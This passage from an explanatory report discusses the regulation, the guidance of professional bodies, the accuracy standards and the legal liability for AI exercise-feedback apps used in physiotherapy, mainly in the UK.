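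The UK is further from settled rules. In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 recommendations a year later. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all of them on 6 October 2026. Acceptance doesn't itself change the law. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reports that a full implementation plan is due by spring 2027.

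The recommendations on classification could affect exercise apps most. HTN reports the Commission's finding that manufacturers declare many AI products to be Class I themselves, which limits understanding of the products' risks and benefits. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that addresses this weakness, and it suggests that some of these products need more than self-registration. An app that corrects patients' exercises after surgery would be a strong candidate for closer checks.

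Another recommendation is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new AI model would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if it performed well in real use. A hospital could introduce an exercise coach this way, with a small group of patients and frequent reviews. It is less clear how this would work for an app that patients download themselves, since no clinic would supervise them.

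The Commission also recommends monitoring AI devices for as long as they are in use. Manufacturers would have a process for reporting declining performance and new risks, and the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices, would be improved. The MHRA is due to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026. The guidance could help with frequent model updates, but reports from patients will miss many errors. The example patient can report a fall, but she may never learn that a correction on her tablet, such as to lift her leg higher, was wrong.

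The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, and patients to know when their care involves AI. Its other recommendations include fines for manufacturers that break the rules and access to redress for patients who receive poor care.

Many respondents to the Commission's call for evidence support reform. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports 761 responses, and HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. Because respondents chose to take part, the figure may exaggerate dissatisfaction among clinicians and patients generally.

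### What professional bodies ask of physiotherapists

The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy (CSP) is the professional body and trade union for physiotherapists in the UK. The central point of its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action* is that physiotherapists remain accountable for care decisions even when AI supports them. The tools they use should comply with device regulations and give patients a clear way to reach a human.

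The CSP also asks for informed consent. The example patient's physiotherapist should explain what the tablet does, how it affects her treatment and what happens to her data. If she prefers to exercise without it, she should have that option where possible and should not lose access to care. The physiotherapist needs to know the app well enough to recognise wrong output and should be able to adapt it to the patient.

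The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy (CSP) warns that camera systems may give incorrect feedback to people with different body types or ways of moving, and that virtual assistants may fail to pass serious problems to a human. It wants tools to have robust evidence from real-world use. If physiotherapists applied that principle strictly, few could recommend language-model feedback to patients recovering from a hip fracture, because researchers have tested most of these systems on healthy people or existing recordings. However, the CSP lets its members decide which of its principles are relevant to their work.

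Guidance in Canada and Australia is similar. The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence Principles for PTs* makes physiotherapists responsible for how they use AI and for all decisions about patients. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *AI in healthcare* advises physiotherapists to use their own judgement even about a tool that the national device regulator has approved. The association's *Accountability in the age of information* argues that technology often increases a clinician's responsibility, and suggests asking under what conditions a system was validated and whether it accounts for the particular patient.

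Many physiotherapists will struggle to answer those questions. The College of Physiotherapists of Manitoba's *Guideline for Physiotherapists on the Implementation of AI in Clinical Practice* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence on which to base a standard is limited. It advises physiotherapists to consult AI experts, which may be less realistic in a clinic with two staff than in a large hospital.

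World Physiotherapy, which represents 129 national organisations, makes fewer demands. It developed eight principles around a summit in Taipei in October 2026, on themes such as transparency, professional capability, accountability and equity. Its *Responsible use of AI in physiotherapy* states that members may use the principles to inform their own approach, and that the principles neither encourage nor require anyone to adopt AI.

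It is reasonable to hold physiotherapists accountable for choosing an app and setting its limits, but less so to hold them solely accountable for every sentence it generates, because they can't read these in advance and may never see most of them. HTN reports that the National Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after a product goes into use.

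### No minimum accuracy

The US and EU laws described above set no numerical accuracy threshold for exercise feedback, and neither do the CSP's principles. World Physiotherapy's summary of its principles and the MHRA's summary of the National Commission's recommendations don't give one either. Researchers have proposed limits, such as an average joint-angle error below 5°, but these are not legal requirements.

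The EU's requirement that manufacturers declare accuracy is useful, but they could choose a flattering measure. For example, a manual could give the 79% overall accuracy of the hypothetical system described earlier without mentioning that more than half of its corrections were false.

Regulators could set minimum detection rates for only the most dangerous errors. A single minimum rate for every product would not work well, because some errors are far more dangerous than others and a threshold based on today's models could soon be too low. But a word like "appropriate" leaves manufacturers and assessors to decide how many missed errors are acceptable.

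The public might welcome firmer rules on accuracy. In workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, the Health Foundation found that accuracy was participants' top priority for regulating healthcare AI, and that they saw human oversight as a critical condition for its use. The MHRA describes the new monitoring recommendations as a direct response to this research. Monitoring can show that a product is getting worse, but someone still has to decide what level of performance is acceptable.

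### Who answers for harm

Suppose a physiotherapist recommends an app to the example patient, whose surgeon has told her not to bend her hip beyond 90°. She bends it further on the app's instructions and is injured. An AI system can't be a defendant, so she would have to claim against a person or organisation.

In England and Wales, existing law would decide a claim for harm caused by AI exercise feedback. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the statement is not legally binding, but it concludes that English law is generally flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) adds that people who suffer harm have remedies even though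 there is no liability law specific to AI.

Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that negligence often determines who is liable when no contract covers the harm. The patient has to show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The likely defendant depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who would probably face the claim |
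|---|---|
| The physiotherapist recommended an app that was unsuitable after hip surgery, or failed to enter the 90° limit | The physiotherapist or her employer |
| She entered the limit correctly, but the software ignored it | The manufacturer |
| The patient reported new hip pain and nobody at the clinic answered the alert | The clinic |
| The patient carried on after the app told her to stop | The same parties, but she might receive less compensation or none |

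These outcomes are likely but not certain, and a court could divide responsibility between several parties. If the physiotherapist had reviewed clips of the patient bending too far and left the programme unchanged, both she and the manufacturer might be at fault. Her employer would usually be liable for her negligence at work.

A clinic that hires a company to run its exercise service may still be responsible for that service. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final legal statement expands on non-delegable duties, which an organisation still owes when someone else does the work. If such a duty applied, the clinic could be liable for the company's failure.

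The patient might also have a claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* notes that the Act makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The Act may not cover an app supplied without hardware. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

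Whichever claim she makes, the patient has to prove what the app told her. A language model may not produce the same sentence again, so the case could depend on whether the company kept a record of the feedback, the measurement and the model version. Without a required level of accuracy, she can't prove negligence just by showing that the app missed a certain share of errors. Experts would have to argue about whether the manufacturer tested the app with reasonable care and whether the physiotherapist had good reason to recommend it.

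Physiotherapists also can't be sure whether their insurance would cover them. The CSP considers AI use within the scope of physiotherapy, but its professional liability policy does not specifically address it. The CSP describes liability as "emerging and not fully established", and lists app developers, clinicians, patients and manufacturers as potentially responsible. A physiotherapist who plans to recommend an app should therefore first ask the insurer whether the policy covers harm from feedback she did not write or see.
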